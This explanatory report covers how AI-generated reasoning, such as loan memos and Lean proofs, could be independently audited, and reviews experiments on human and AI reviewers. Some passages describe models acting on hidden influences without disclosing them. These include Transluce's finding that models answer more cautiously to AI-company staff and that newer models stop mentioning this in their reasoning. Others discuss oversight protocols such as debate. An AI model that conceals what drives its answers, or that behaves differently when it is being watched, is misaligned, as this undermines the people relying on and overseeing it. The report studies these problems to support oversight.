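# What skills and institutions a profession of AI reasoning auditors would need

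## What it means to audit an AI system's reasoning

This report uses "AI reasoning audit", which is not an established term, to mean an independent check of whether an argument written by an AI system supports its conclusion well enough for someone to rely on it. Such checks are needed because AI now also drafts documents that argue for a decision, whereas banks and insurers long used it mainly to produce numbers, such as a credit score or the probability of a claim. More than 85% of the large banks under European supervision use AI in some form, the European Central Bank's Machado (2026) told an industry audience in *Technology is neutral, governance is not*, and text-writing AI has spread into contract reviews, regulatory interpretation and internal policy work. PYMNTS's *AI Is Changing How Banks Decide Who Gets a Business Loan* (2026) describes banks that let AI draft loan memos, often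 without updating their own rules. S&P Global's *A Bank Uses AI Backed by Trusted Data* (2026), a vendor's case study and so not a neutral source, describes a European bank whose credit risk team uses AI to produce its credit memos.

In this invented example, a company that runs a refrigerated warehouse asks a bank for a ten-year loan of $14 million to build a second one. An AI system reads three years of accounts, the customer contracts, a market report and the bank's correspondence about the company, then writes a 40-page memo recommending approval. Its main argument is that the company's operations bring in $3.0 million of cash a year and the loan would cost about $2.0 million a year in interest and repayments. The cash therefore covers the payments 1.5 times, above the bank's required minimum of 1.25. Someone must now decide whether the bank may rely on the memo, which involves three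 questions that are easy to confuse.

### Three questions about one memo

The checker asks whether the premises are true and complete. Truth is easier to check, by comparing the $3.0 million with the accounts and the bank statements, than completeness. Suppose that one supermarket chain accounts for $0.9 million of that cash, and that its contract runs out in eight months. The contract was in the file but is not mentioned in the memo. The memo's figures and arithmetic are all correct, yet without the supermarket the cash falls to $2.1 million and covers the payments only 1.05 times, well under the bank's limit. Rereading the memo would not reveal this. The checker needs the file and enough knowledge of warehousing to ask who the customers are.

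A checker can largely assess whether a conclusion follows from an argument without knowing whether the company will in fact repay. *RAudit* (Chang and Geng, 2026) bases its protocol on that restriction. Its auditor, itself an AI model, has no access to the right answer and looks only at whether the steps of an argument support its conclusion. It scores four things: whether the conclusion follows from the steps, whether each claim has evidence behind it, whether the argument deals with competing explanations, and whether the evidence is of the right kind for the claim. If the loan memo moves from "warehouse companies with two sites grow faster" to "a second site will make this company grow", its evidence is of the wrong kind, because it uses a correlation to support a claim about cause. Companies that are already growing fast may be the ones that build second sites.

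Chang and Geng tried the protocol on 500 school-level mathematics problems to which they had added a confident but wrong hint. The hint cut the accuracy of Llama 3.3 70B, by now an old model, from 96.2% to 90.2%, and a round of blind criticism raised it to 96.6%. So an auditor who does not know the answer can still be useful. But a school mathematics problem, unlike a loan file, comes with all its premises. Given only the memo, the same auditor could well have passed the argument with the missing supermarket.

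The remaining question is whether the reasoning text shows what led the model to its answer. *Reasoning text*, also called chain of thought, is the step-by-step text that a model writes before its answer. In the loan case, it is a log separate from the finished memo, and the bank may not be able to see it. Suppose the file also held an email in which the bank's relationship manager hoped that "this one goes through". The reasoning text covers only cash flow and collateral. The checker removes the email and runs the system several more times on the otherwise identical file, and now it consistently recommends refusal. The email changed the recommendation, but neither the log nor the memo mentions it.

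Researchers call the missing property *faithfulness*. *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) uses the definition from Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), who described a faithful interpretation as one that "accurately represents the reasoning process behind the model's prediction". A text can be unfaithful because it gives reasons that were not the real ones, or because it leaves out something that affected the answer. The email is an example of the second.

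*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) defines the idea more precisely. Let P be the prompt (here, the instructions and the loan file), C the reasoning text and A the answer. In faithful reasoning, the prompt affects the answer only through the text (P → C → A). In unfaithful reasoning, the prompt also affects the answer directly (P → A). For reasoning to be faithful, the text must be sufficient, so that it determines the answer; complete, so that it captures everything in the prompt that bears on the answer; and necessary, so that disturbing the text changes the answer. The last condition is needed because a text can fit an answer perfectly and still be an after-the-fact justification.

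A checker can test these conditions by experiment. *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026) lists four older probes: asking for the answer without any reasoning, inserting mistakes into the reasoning, paraphrasing it, and replacing it with meaningless filler. If someone changes the $3.0 million in the log to $1.0 million and the system still recommends approval, the recommendation probably did not depend on the cash-flow analysis. A checker who removes an email only needs to be able to rerun the system, but editing the log requires deeper access, which a bank renting its AI from a supplier may not have.

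Hidden influences of this sort are common in experiments. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) recounts that Turpin and colleagues in 2023 and Chen and colleagues in 2025 both found that models often base their answers on a hint in the prompt without ever mentioning it. A more recent example comes from Transluce, a nonprofit AI laboratory whose work is covered in Krywko's magazine article *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* (September 2026). Transluce's researchers kept the tasks the same and varied who the model was supposedly talking to. Models tended to answer more cautiously when that person worked for an AI company, though the average effect was small. Older models sometimes wrote in their reasoning text that they had recognised the person, but newer models no longer do this.

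*Legibility is Not Interpretability* also cites contrary work from 2025, which found that reasoning text tends to be faithful when the model needs it to reach the answer. This gives auditors some reason to trust the written steps of a long cash-flow calculation, but less reason to trust the reasoning given for the final verdict, which a capable model could perhaps reach without writing anything down.

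A yes to one of the three questions does not settle the other two. The supermarket memo has a sound inference but is missing a premise, while the claim about second sites draws a bad inference from a true premise. Even a perfectly faithful log may record a terrible argument, and a memo may happen to be right although its log is unfaithful.

In the last case, someone checking a loan memo still has reason to care how the model reached its conclusion, even if the premises are true and complete and the conclusion follows. The memo's forty pages hold only a small part of what was in the file. If something other than the credit analysis fixed the recommendation, it may also have influenced which facts were included. The answer to the third question therefore helps the checker decide how hard to look for missing premises. This concern doesn't seem to apply to a mathematical proof, because everything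 the conclusion depends on is on the page and a reader can check it without knowing how it was produced.

### Why a good average is not enough

Auditing a system's reasoning is different from testing how often the system is right. Suppose the bank runs the system on 1,000 past loan applications and finds that its recommendation matched the outcome in 950 of them. That result doesn't show whether the recommendation in the warehouse memo is right. If 950 of those borrowers repaid, a system that recommended approval every time, without any reasoning, would also be right 95% of the time. Chang and Geng point out that running a system repeatedly and taking the most common answer improves average performance but cannot detect when an individual chain of reasoning fails.

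*How AI Adoption Might Affect Bank Lending* (Spiegel and colleagues, 2026) reports that banks using AI more intensively tend to have higher returns on assets and also higher shares of problem loans. This is a correlation, and heavy users of AI may differ from other banks in ways unrelated to AI. Still, the figures suggest that a bank could be satisfied with its overall returns while many individual loans went wrong.

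Likewise, an audit of one memo cannot replace the test on a thousand, because some borrowers will default even when the memo is well argued. Only a long record shows whether a given system is reliable when it writes that "the borrower will probably repay."

### The words for checking

People who check things for a living use a set of words that sound alike and carry different promises.

*Evaluation* is the broadest of these terms. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses it for any activity that measures or analyses the properties of an AI system or of the organisation that runs it. Measuring a car's braking distance is an evaluation, whether or not anyone has made a claim about the brakes.

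In an *audit*, as Brundage and colleagues define it, a qualified party systematically examines an organisation's records, activities and claims to give assurance that stated information is accurate or that the organisation meets a standard. An accountant, for example, compares a company's reported sales with its invoices. Brundage and colleagues propose audits of the companies that develop the most capable AI, not of firms that merely use it. Such an audit could find no fault with the developer of the memo-writing system even if nobody had read the memo.

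*Validation* is a check that a model is sound and fit for its intended use, usually by staff who did not build it. A bank's validators might question the assumptions behind a new credit-scoring formula and test it on last year's borrowers. The *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued jointly by the Federal Reserve and two other US bank regulators, calls for both steps. It excludes AI that generates text, so it would not cover the system that wrote the warehouse memo.

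The purpose of all this activity is *assurance*, which is work by someone other than the maker that gives users grounds for confidence. A surveyor who inspects a house for the buyer provides it. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* treats AI assurance as a way to measure and evaluate systems and to communicate the results, a part that is easy to forget. Auditors of company accounts call the communication problem the "expectations gap", the difference between what the public believes an audit guarantees and what the auditor has agreed to do. A clean audit of the warehouse memo would mean that its argument supports lending, but some bank directors would surely take it to mean that the company will repay.

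*Certification* is a formal statement that a person, process or organisation meets a standard. IAF's *What is certification?* (2021), from the former international forum of accreditation bodies, gives food safety management as one field with such a standard, so a bakery might hold a certificate. *Accreditation* is a formal finding by an authorised body that a certifier, tester or inspector is competent and impartial. In the bakery's case, it applies to the firm that issued the certificate. UKAS, the national accreditation service, does this work in Britain, and ISMS.online's *Can the UK create a multibillion pound AI assurance sector* reports a government suggestion that it could also accredit firms that assess AI. *Registration* is entry on an official list that a person or firm must join before offering a service. It need not involve a test of competence, so a café can join its local council's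 list of food businesses without proving that it cooks well.

*Independence* means that the checker has no stake in the result and the maker cannot dictate it, as with a referee whom neither team employs. Sources differ on how much independence is needed. Brundage and colleagues want third parties who disclose their financial ties and observe a waiting period when they move between auditing and industry. The Federal Reserve accepts employees of the same bank if they are independent enough to stay objective. It also requires expertise and the standing to bring about changes, and calls the combination *effective challenge*. An outsider with no stake in the loan but no power to stop it would not meet this standard.

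### Who could do the work

The occupation of AI reasoning auditor does not exist, though some people call themselves AI auditors. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician whom Krywko interviewed, says he has audited around 30 AI companies. Krywko reports that no standard exists for what a rigorous audit involves and that qualified people are scarce. According to ISMS.online, the British government thinks it is probably still too early for a regulated professional body and a professional standard even in AI assurance, a much broader field.

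Auditors could come from several groups, each of which would bring a different strength to the warehouse memo. Bank model validators question assumptions that their colleagues would rather not revisit. Actuaries, who estimate the cost of future insurance claims, are used to signing their names to judgements about uncertain events. Rating analysts write opinions on whether borrowers will repay, so their work is the closest in subject to the memo. Accountants trace figures back to records. AI evaluators test models and know how to run the experiment with the email, which the other groups probably don't. Subject experts, in this case people who have lent to warehouses, would ask about the supermarket. Chiodo argues that an audit team needs a counterpart for every role in the team that developed the system. If that also holds for auditing reasoning, none of these groups is enough alone.

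Evidence can partly settle who could do the job credibly. Experiments on people who check machine reasoning measure a *detection rate*, the share of real errors that a reviewer finds, and a *false alarm rate*, the share of sound arguments that a reviewer wrongly marks as flawed. A computer-checked mathematical proof is at the opposite extreme from a loan memo, because a machine can settle whether the conclusion follows and people can concentrate on the rest. Bank validation, actuarial review and credit rating are useful precedents because their practitioners have long judged models and lengthy technical arguments with money at stake, often while being paid by the party under review. They also work in financial services, which *What is AI assurance*, from the British professional body for computing, BCS, places among the most advanced sectors in AI assurance, crediting established compliance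 regimes and a culture of external audit. Today's AI assurance firms, the accreditation schemes growing up around them and the first laws to require AI audits or register AI auditors have a shorter record, but a profession would have to start with them.

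## Experiments on people checking machine reasoning

A reviewer's detection rate means little without the false alarm rate, because someone who rejects every argument catches every error. The false alarm rate also means little alone, since a reviewer can keep it at zero by approving everything. Experiments are therefore most informative when they mix flawed and sound arguments and report both rates, but few do.

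### Readers without help

Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, measured both rates in 800 people recruited through an online marketplace for small paid jobs. Each person saw a picture and a short description of a social situation, an AI model's reasoning about whether the behaviour in it was acceptable, and the model's verdict. The researchers left some of the reasoning intact and damaged the rest in one of three ways. They removed a premise or a step (an omission), inserted a statement that contradicted another (a contradiction), or added a detail that appeared in neither the picture nor the description (a fabrication). Participants then said whether the reasoning contained a factual or logical error.

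Readers caught 69.0% of the contradictions and 66.3% of the fabrications but only 39.4% of the omissions, and they flagged 15.5% of the clean texts. An omission, like the supermarket contract in the warehouse memo, leaves nothing on the page for a reader to point at. Omissions, the errors readers were worst at finding, were also the most common errors in untampered explanations by six AI models.

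Readers who missed an error agreed with the verdict and trusted the model about as much as people who had read error-free reasoning. Readers also flagged texts with hedged wording ("might", "perhaps") more often than texts with confident wording ("clearly", "without doubt"), 50.4% versus 40.5%, although the researchers had assigned the wording at random.

Moral judgements about pictures are very different from credit analysis, and the researchers planted the errors themselves. The wording of the question may also partly explain the low figure for omissions. Someone who noticed a gap might not call it a "factual or logical error", and Park and colleagues accept that some of the missing steps may have seemed too obvious to mention.

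Even so, the rates allow a rough calculation of how much such a review helps. Suppose these readers review 1,000 arguments, 100 of which contain an omission. They flag about 39 of those 100, along with 15.5% of the 900 sound arguments, or about 140. Only 22% of the 179 flagged arguments are therefore flawed. About 61 of the 821 arguments that pass still contain an omission, so the review lowers the risk in an approved argument from 10% to 7.4%. If the flaws are contradictions instead of omissions, 33% of the flagged arguments and 3.9% of the approved ones are flawed. These calculations apply lay readers' rates to an assumed error rate, so they illustrate the problem and do not estimate the risk at any real bank.

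A second reader would help somewhat. If two people read each argument independently and it passed only when neither objected, the risk in an approved argument would fall to about 5.4%, with about 257 false alarms. But two readers with similar backgrounds would probably overlook many of the same omissions, so the second would help less.

Park's readers judged whether reasoning was sound. *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts* (Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg, 2025) tested whether people can tell which steps in a reasoning text influenced later ones, which is closer to faithfulness. To find the right answers, the researchers chose a target sentence in a reasoning text, deleted only one earlier sentence, and had the model write the target again. They switched off randomness so that only the deletion could make a difference. If the new sentence meant something different, the target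 depended on the deleted sentence. A second AI model rated how similar the two versions were from 0 to 10, and the researchers used only the clear cases, counting 2 or less as a change and 8 or more as no change.

One of their questions shows how odd the results can be. James runs three 60-metre sprints, three times a week, and the model has to work out how many metres that makes. Its reasoning text reaches the target sentence, "Each sprint is 60 meters." Participants chose among four earlier sentences:

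- A: a remark that James is doing sprints
- B: a restatement of the problem, including the 60 metres
- C: "Hmm, let me break this down step by step"
- D: an announcement that the model will first look at the components

The correct answer is C, although B looks right because it contains the number. The model still writes that each sprint is 60 metres when B is removed, presumably because the figure is also in the problem. But without C, it instead starts a sentence about what it should find first.

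The 80 participants all had at least a bachelor's degree, and each answered 50 such questions. They were right 29% of the time, against 25% for guessing, even though every question gave the beginning of the altered sentence as a hint. The best participant scored 48%. People with a background in science or engineering did no better than others (28% against 30%), and neither did people who used AI often. On half of the questions, at least half of the participants chose the same answer, but that answer was correct only about 40% of the time. The model that wrote the text affected scores more than the reader did. Participants scored 37.8% on texts by DeepSeek-R1 and 20.9%, below chance, on texts by Qwen-3.

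The experiment undermines the idea that a careful reader can work out from a log what drove the model. Removing the relationship manager's email and rerunning the system, as in the loan example, is a better method because it does not rely on the reader's sense of how the text fits together. These figures do not show that educated people cannot follow simple arithmetic. The test measured what affects the next sentence, not the final answer, and the model would presumably have reached 540 metres with or without its "Hmm". The problems were also at school level, and the models were open ones from 2025.

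### Specialists

We might expect more of people who know the subject. In *FindTheFlaws*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) assembled long answers to difficult questions in several fields, with experts' notes on which were flawed and why. They then compared the best AI models of 2025 with people at sorting sound material from flawed and at naming the error in the flawed material.

| Material | Human reviewers | Sorting score, people / best model | Errors correctly named, people / best model |
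|---|---|---|---|
| Answers to medical exam questions | One clinician | 0.55 / 0.94 | 34% / 80% |
| Surgery, sentence by sentence | Majority of three clinicians | 0.94 / 0.94 | 85% / 82% |
| US contract and evidence law, sentence by sentence | Legal experts | 0.91 / 0.90 | 59% / 82% |
| Arguments about whether a program works | Programmers | 0.89 / 0.97 | 60% / 77% |
| Arguments about programs with the right verdict but faulty reasons | Programmers | not measured | 26% / 40% |

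The sorting score, F1, runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of sound material that the reviewer approved with the share of approved material that was sound. On the medical questions, 62 of the 222 answers were sound, so a reviewer who approved everything would have scored about 0.44, not far below the single clinician's 0.55.

The single clinician's poor result and the three surgery reviewers' good one can't be compared directly, because their tasks differed. The researchers had picked the medical questions because they tripped up AI models, and the clinician had to judge each answer as a whole. The reviewers judged single sentences, and only 39 of the sentences in their test were flawed. Recchia and colleagues say that a panel might have done better on the medical questions. An AI model also decided whether two descriptions of an error matched, which could favour descriptions written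 in a model's style. Still, the gap on the medical questions is very large, and the models that produced it are more than a year old.

The last row of the table, where the argument reached the correct verdict on a program but gave the wrong reasons, probably matters most for an auditor. Programmers named the real fault 26% of the time and the best model 40%, although experts also disagreed about what counted as the fault. Both the programmers and the model seem to check arguments more closely when the conclusion is wrong. Readers in Park's study were also less likely to report an error when they agreed with the verdict. As AI systems become right more often, a growing share of the bad arguments that reach an auditor will have acceptable conclusions.

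Specialists also have to hold on to their own judgement when a machine contradicts it. *Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion and discount evidence against it. The clearest measurement comes from a mammogram study by Dratsch and colleagues, described in the review article *Augmentation or erosion?* Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms while seeing what they took to be an AI system's suggestions. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the accuracy of inexperienced radiologists fell from 79.7% to 19.8%, and that of very experienced ones from 82.3% to 45.5%. Experience helped, but even the most experienced group got over half of those cases wrong. The suggestions gave only a category, with no argument for it.

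People may be more drawn to a machine's answer when it comes with arguments and evidence. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, studied 46 dermatology physicians from 21 countries. Each physician answered a question alone, then saw an AI system's answer with its cited sources, judged whether each source supported that answer, and could revise their own. The system raised accuracy over 736 decisions from 70.8% to 82.6%, as physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones.

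The harm was concentrated in the 48 decisions where the physician had been right and the AI wrong. When none of the sources seemed to support the AI, physicians kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases. When at least one source did, they kept it in only 8 of 23. These numbers are small, and the researchers did not assign the citations at random, so the questions with convincing sources may have been harder. But these physicians had read the sources, as a conscientious auditor is supposed to do. A source can support a statement while the conclusion is still wrong, and tracing claims back to documents, which accountants are good at, will not reveal that.

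Trials of physicians working with AI have had similar results. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises three randomised trials. In one, access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve diagnosis, and in the other two, physicians did better with AI than with conventional resources. Physicians with AI did not reliably outperform the AI alone in any of the three. If they had caught a good share of the AI's errors and added few of their own, they should have done better than it did. *AI Consilium* also cites a study in which deliberately biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations of the advice did not remove the effect.

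For lawyers, there are more signs of trouble than measurements. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, found over 1,000 court filings with fabricated citations, and the number is growing each year. This shows that many filers do not check at all, but it gives no detection rate for those who do. Public defenders interviewed for *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025) worried more about subtler errors. One described legal research tools that cite a real case for a principle it does not contain. A search for the case name would not reveal this error, so a checker would have to read the judgment.

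A reviewer who doesn't know a field's conventions may be unable to see some errors. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) reports tests in which AI reviewers looked for bugs planted in short programs. Some of the bugs broke an industry convention, such as dividing an annual insurance premium by 365 days where the convention calls for the actual number of days. Nothing in the code itself shows that this is wrong. Detection ranged from 0% to 100%, depending on how obscure the convention was and which model did the reviewing. Each test had only five bugs, so the percentages mean little, but a human reviewer who had never worked in insurance would face the same problem.

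### Reviewers with tools, guidance and critics

If unaided checking is weak, one remedy is to give the reviewer time and a method. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Confirmation Bias* with 106 British freelancers, who each answered 48 questions over several weeks. The questions covered contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban (an invented language), and each had two possible answers. Participants first said how confident they were in each option. Then they saw an answer with reasons from GPT-4, which they knew to be "correct most of the time, but not all of the time", and spent about 20 minutes researching it online. Half also received a list of research questions that GPT-4 had written for checking that particular answer.

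After roughly 16 hours of research per participant, the group with guidance got 73% right and the group without it got 74%. GPT-4 alone got 75%, so copying its answers would have been at least as accurate.

After doing their research, participants were more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong, though their confidence rose less than when it was right. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to *confirmation bias*, the tendency to look for and favour evidence that fits what one already believes. Several participants explained that they had found nothing that specifically contradicted the AI and had taken this as support. Finding nothing is weak evidence, because a non-expert with 20 minutes will usually find no contradiction even when the answer is wrong, if the refutation is hard to find. On the questions that GPT-4 had got wrong, experts thought that only 39% of its suggested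 lines of research would help a non-expert towards the right answer.

Bowman and colleagues had reported better results in 2022, when people working with a model beat both people and models working alone. Recchia and colleagues reexamined the transcripts from that experiment and found that, on the factual questions, people who got the right answer had exchanged fewer messages with the model than people who got the wrong one. This is consistent with people answering what they knew and deferring to the model on everything else. That strategy raises average accuracy, but it doesn't involve checking the model's arguments, and it stops helping once the model knows more than the person on nearly every question.

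Another remedy is *debate*, in which one AI model defends an answer, another attacks it, and a weaker judge decides. Early results were mixed. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024), Kenton, Siegel and colleagues found that AI judges did better after a debate than after hearing a single advocate, but not consistently better than when they answered alone.

*When does debate help a weak judge?*, a later study by Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, also used AI judges, on programming and logic puzzles whose answers a computer can check. In three of five pairings of debater and judge, adding a critic raised the judge's score by 14 to 16 percentage points compared with one-sided advocacy. In the other two it made almost no difference. The critic helped when it was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and when the judge checked the critic's claims.

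In one successful case, a program had to build a tree, a branching diagram of connected points, whose branch sizes add up to a requested total. The program refused a request only if the total was smaller than the number of points. Without a critic, the judge tested only the sample cases that came with the program, found no problem and approved it. The critic pointed out that the smallest possible total for n points is 2n − 1. With three points, the top one counts as a branch of size three and the two below it as one each, which makes five, but the program would accept a request for three. The judge checked this example and rejected the program. The judge's check without the critic was like recalculating every figure in the warehouse memo without asking what was missing from the file.

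In a failed case, the critic was again right when it pointed out that a program gave the wrong result for an input of zero. The judge wrote out a table of checks that included a special rule for zero, which the program did not contain, and overruled the objection. Judges in the two unsuccessful pairings did their own checking in only 31% and 53% of the debates they decided correctly, compared with more than 90% in the successful pairings. The critic's first message alone did as well as a full debate.

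Elasky and colleagues tested only five pairings, used no human judges, and asked no questions as open-ended as whether a borrower will repay. Their conditions could still plausibly apply to people. An objection is most useful when it reduces a large judgement to a small claim the reviewer can check, such as "the largest customer's contract runs out in eight months".

Software can also change how the reasoning looks. Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, gave each of 125 students ten AI solutions to school mathematics problems. One group read plain text, and another saw the same steps as a diagram, with arrows between the quantities and buttons for moving through it one step at a time. The text group judged 73.5% of the solutions correctly, and the diagram group judged 85.6% correctly.

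However, nine of every ten solutions were flawed, so a student who rejected all of them would have scored 90%, above the average of either group. The experiment therefore provides very little evidence about how often students reject correct solutions. The results for locating the faulty step are more convincing, because students couldn't do that by rejecting everything. Students with the diagram found the step 85.2% of the time, compared with 66.1% for those with plain text.

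Other tools look for the errors themselves. In *When the Chain Breaks*, Chen, Sritharan and colleagues (2026) built ReasonDiag, a program that splits a reasoning text into sentences and checks facts and logic separately. Suppose a model writes that the Hubble telescope went into orbit in 1992 and then subtracts 1992 from 2025 to get its age. A web search should catch the date, which is two years too late, but a logic checker accepts the subtraction because it follows from the premise.

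In 13 long reasoning texts totaling more than 2,000 sentences, ReasonDiag found 80% of the errors, but only 31% of the sentences it flagged were wrong. The human reviewer has to rule out the other 69%. Sixteen people who tried it rated it highly, about 6 out of 7 for locating errors, but Chen and colleagues did not measure whether it helped them find more errors. In law, Liu and colleagues saw a similar pattern when they used GPT-5 to look for planted citation errors. It found 84.4% of them, but its overall score implies that fewer than half of its flags were correct.

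The wording of the question greatly affects how many omissions an AI reviewer finds. Park and colleagues gave AI models the same damaged reasoning they had given their human readers. When asked in general terms whether there was an error, the models found 31% of the omissions. When given a list of possible error types, they found 79% but also flagged 20% of the clean texts. When the instructions focused on omissions, they found 90% but flagged half of the clean texts.

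By the earlier calculation, the list of error types is the better setting. If 10% of arguments contain a hidden omission, about 2.8% of the arguments approved with the list are flawed. The narrower instructions reduce this only to 2.2%, while raising false alarms from 180 to 450 per 1,000 arguments. A list of error types might also help human reviewers, but Park and colleagues did not test that.

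### Would trained auditors do better?

Most of this evidence comes from participants who were not auditors, so it may understate what auditors would find. Many were lay people who had one short text, no file, no training in the task and no reputation at stake, and the models whose mistakes they looked at are now out of date. A credit specialist with three days, the full loan file and permission to rerun the system could well find many more mistakes.

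Part of the objection is right. Experienced radiologists resisted wrong suggestions far better than beginners did, and three clinicians together matched the best model on surgery. The freelancers in Recchia's experiment could not have known what a good contract lawyer knows. None of the experiments trained people to audit AI reasoning before testing them, so they cannot show that such training would fail.

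The experiments do show that some obvious substitutes for training are not enough. General education and a scientific background made no difference in Levy's test. Long clinical experience reduced automation bias, but much of it remained, and reading the sources sometimes led physicians away from a correct answer. A bank that hires clever graduates or senior specialists and tells them to be careful has no good reason to assume they will find the missing contract. The bank could test them by planting known errors in some of the memos they review.

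More time does not reliably improve checking either. In Levy's test, people who spent longer on a question were no more likely to get it right, and 20 minutes of research did not help the freelancers beat the machine. Checking also takes time away from other work, as *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (2025) found in a randomised trial with software engineers. Showing reviewers AI-written corrections next to their colleagues' code made reviews take 5.5% longer, because reviewers felt responsible for checking the corrections as well. The slowdown disappeared when the team hid the corrections from reviewers by default. The trial did not measure how many errors reviewers caught.

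None of these experiments used a text as long as a 40-page memo. The solutions in Zhou's study had four to seven steps, and even the longest reasoning texts in the ReasonDiag tests had only a few hundred sentences. The available evidence on length is indirect. Experienced users told Chen and colleagues that long reasoning texts were repetitive and that they lost track of which premise supported which conclusion. The review article *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer to a machine more as its output gets harder to verify. Both findings suggest that detection rates would be lower for a long memo than for a paragraph, unless the auditor has a way to break the memo into parts.

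Newer models weaken the objection further. They make fewer mistakes, but this does not make the remaining ones easier to find. *First, do NOHARM* (2025), a study of AI advice to physicians, warns that high accuracy can make people more likely to accept an error. More capable models could also be harder to oversee, a possibility the UK AI Security Institute examines in *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, drawing on 25 expert interviews.

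Rarer errors also make each alarm less likely to be correct. Suppose better models cut the share of arguments with a hidden omission from 10% to 2%, while reviewers catch omissions and raise false alarms at the same rates as Park's readers. Of 1,000 arguments, they would flag about 8 of the 20 flawed ones and 152 of the 980 sound ones. Only one alarm in twenty would be correct, and the people who act on the alarms would probably soon stop taking them seriously.

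## The computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model, Claude. At about 17 million lines, the proof was too long for anyone to read. Mathematicians were still able to establish by the next day that it was correct, because it was written in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a mathematical argument.

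The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, concerns the zeta function. For numbers s greater than 1, the function is the infinite sum 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + …, and mathematicians extend it in a standard way to complex numbers, which have a real and an imaginary part. The function is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. The hypothesis is that every other zero has a real part of exactly 1/2. The positions of these zeros govern how evenly the prime numbers are spread.

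In Lean, each step of a proof must follow by fixed rules from definitions and earlier results. A small program called the kernel accepts or rejects each step. Most authors build on Mathlib, a shared library of definitions and theorems that human experts review. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that Alpöge released only Lean code because written versions of the argument came to more than 250,000 pages.

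The checkers already had a procedure, which the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had published eight days earlier in Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). It consists of four questions to ask about any such proof. Does the formal statement match the claim in ordinary language? Does the code compile, meaning that Lean can process all of it without errors? Does it prove that statement and not some other? Could it be exploiting a bug in Lean's kernel?

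### A valid proof of the wrong statement

Lean can confirm that a proof establishes a statement, but a person has to confirm that the statement is the intended one. Suppose an author wants to use Lean to prove Goldbach's conjecture, which says that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. The author means to define a prime as a whole number, 2 or larger, that is not the product d × e of two whole numbers that are both 2 or larger, but types d × d instead of d × e. The definition then rules out only square numbers, such as 4, 9 and 16, so 6 and 15 count as primes.

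With this definition the conjecture has a very short proof. The even number n can be written as 2 + (n − 2), or as 3 + (n − 3) if n − 2 is a square, since two neighbouring numbers of this size are never both squares. For 18 this gives 3 + 15. Every kernel would accept the proof, because it is correct for the numbers the author calls prime, but a reader who looked at the definition for a minute would reject it.

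In *What "Lean-Verified" Means, and What It Does Not*, the pseudonymous Sonny built small Lean files with faults of this kind, including one in which 1 counts as a prime. Three files with misleading definitions or types passed every automated check, and only reading them exposed the faults. Mistakes that make a statement false are less dangerous, because nobody could prove the statement and the mistake would come to light. Buzzard gives the example of a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that mistakenly allows zero, which is false because 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

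Mismatches between words and code are common. In October 2026 OpenAI released hundreds of AI-written mathematics papers, 290 of them with Lean code. The Xena Project post reports that in about 38 of these, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had not claimed that it did, but a reader who saw "checked in Lean" could easily assume the main theorem had been checked. Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* describes a website's review of its own 26 Lean files. Six kernels accepted all of them, yet thirteen statements on the site claimed more than the files proved.

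For the Riemann hypothesis, this part of the audit was unusually easy. The formal statement was already in Mathlib, and *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) had described it in a journal more than a year before the proof appeared. So the people who chose the wording of the claim had no stake in this proof. The statement fits on one line: if the zeta function is zero at s, and s is neither 1 nor one of −2, −4, −6 and so on, then the real part of s is 1/2. Even this line takes some knowledge of Lean to read. The zeta function has no value at 1, but Lean requires every function to have a value everywhere, so the statement has to exclude 1. "1/2" means a half only because the real part of s is a real number; if Lean were dividing whole numbers, it would round 1/2 down to 0.

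According to *The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, as a treemap*, two of the release's 175,187 files contain everything it claims to prove. Other theorems require much more reading. The company Axiom produced a computer-checked classification of finite simple groups whose statement relies on about 5,600 lines of definitions, most of them in an AI-written library. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the hardest definitions carefully.

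### Assumptions, kernels and repeat runs

An axiom is a statement that Lean accepts without proof, so a careless or dishonest author could prove anything by adding one. Lean can list the axioms behind any theorem. The five theorems in Alpöge's release, including the hypothesis and a generalised version, depend only on Lean's three standard axioms. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) also confirms that the 8,322 Mathlib files in Sutherland's copy matched the official ones byte for byte. Without that comparison, someone could have edited a Mathlib definition to change the meaning of the one-line statement without changing its text.

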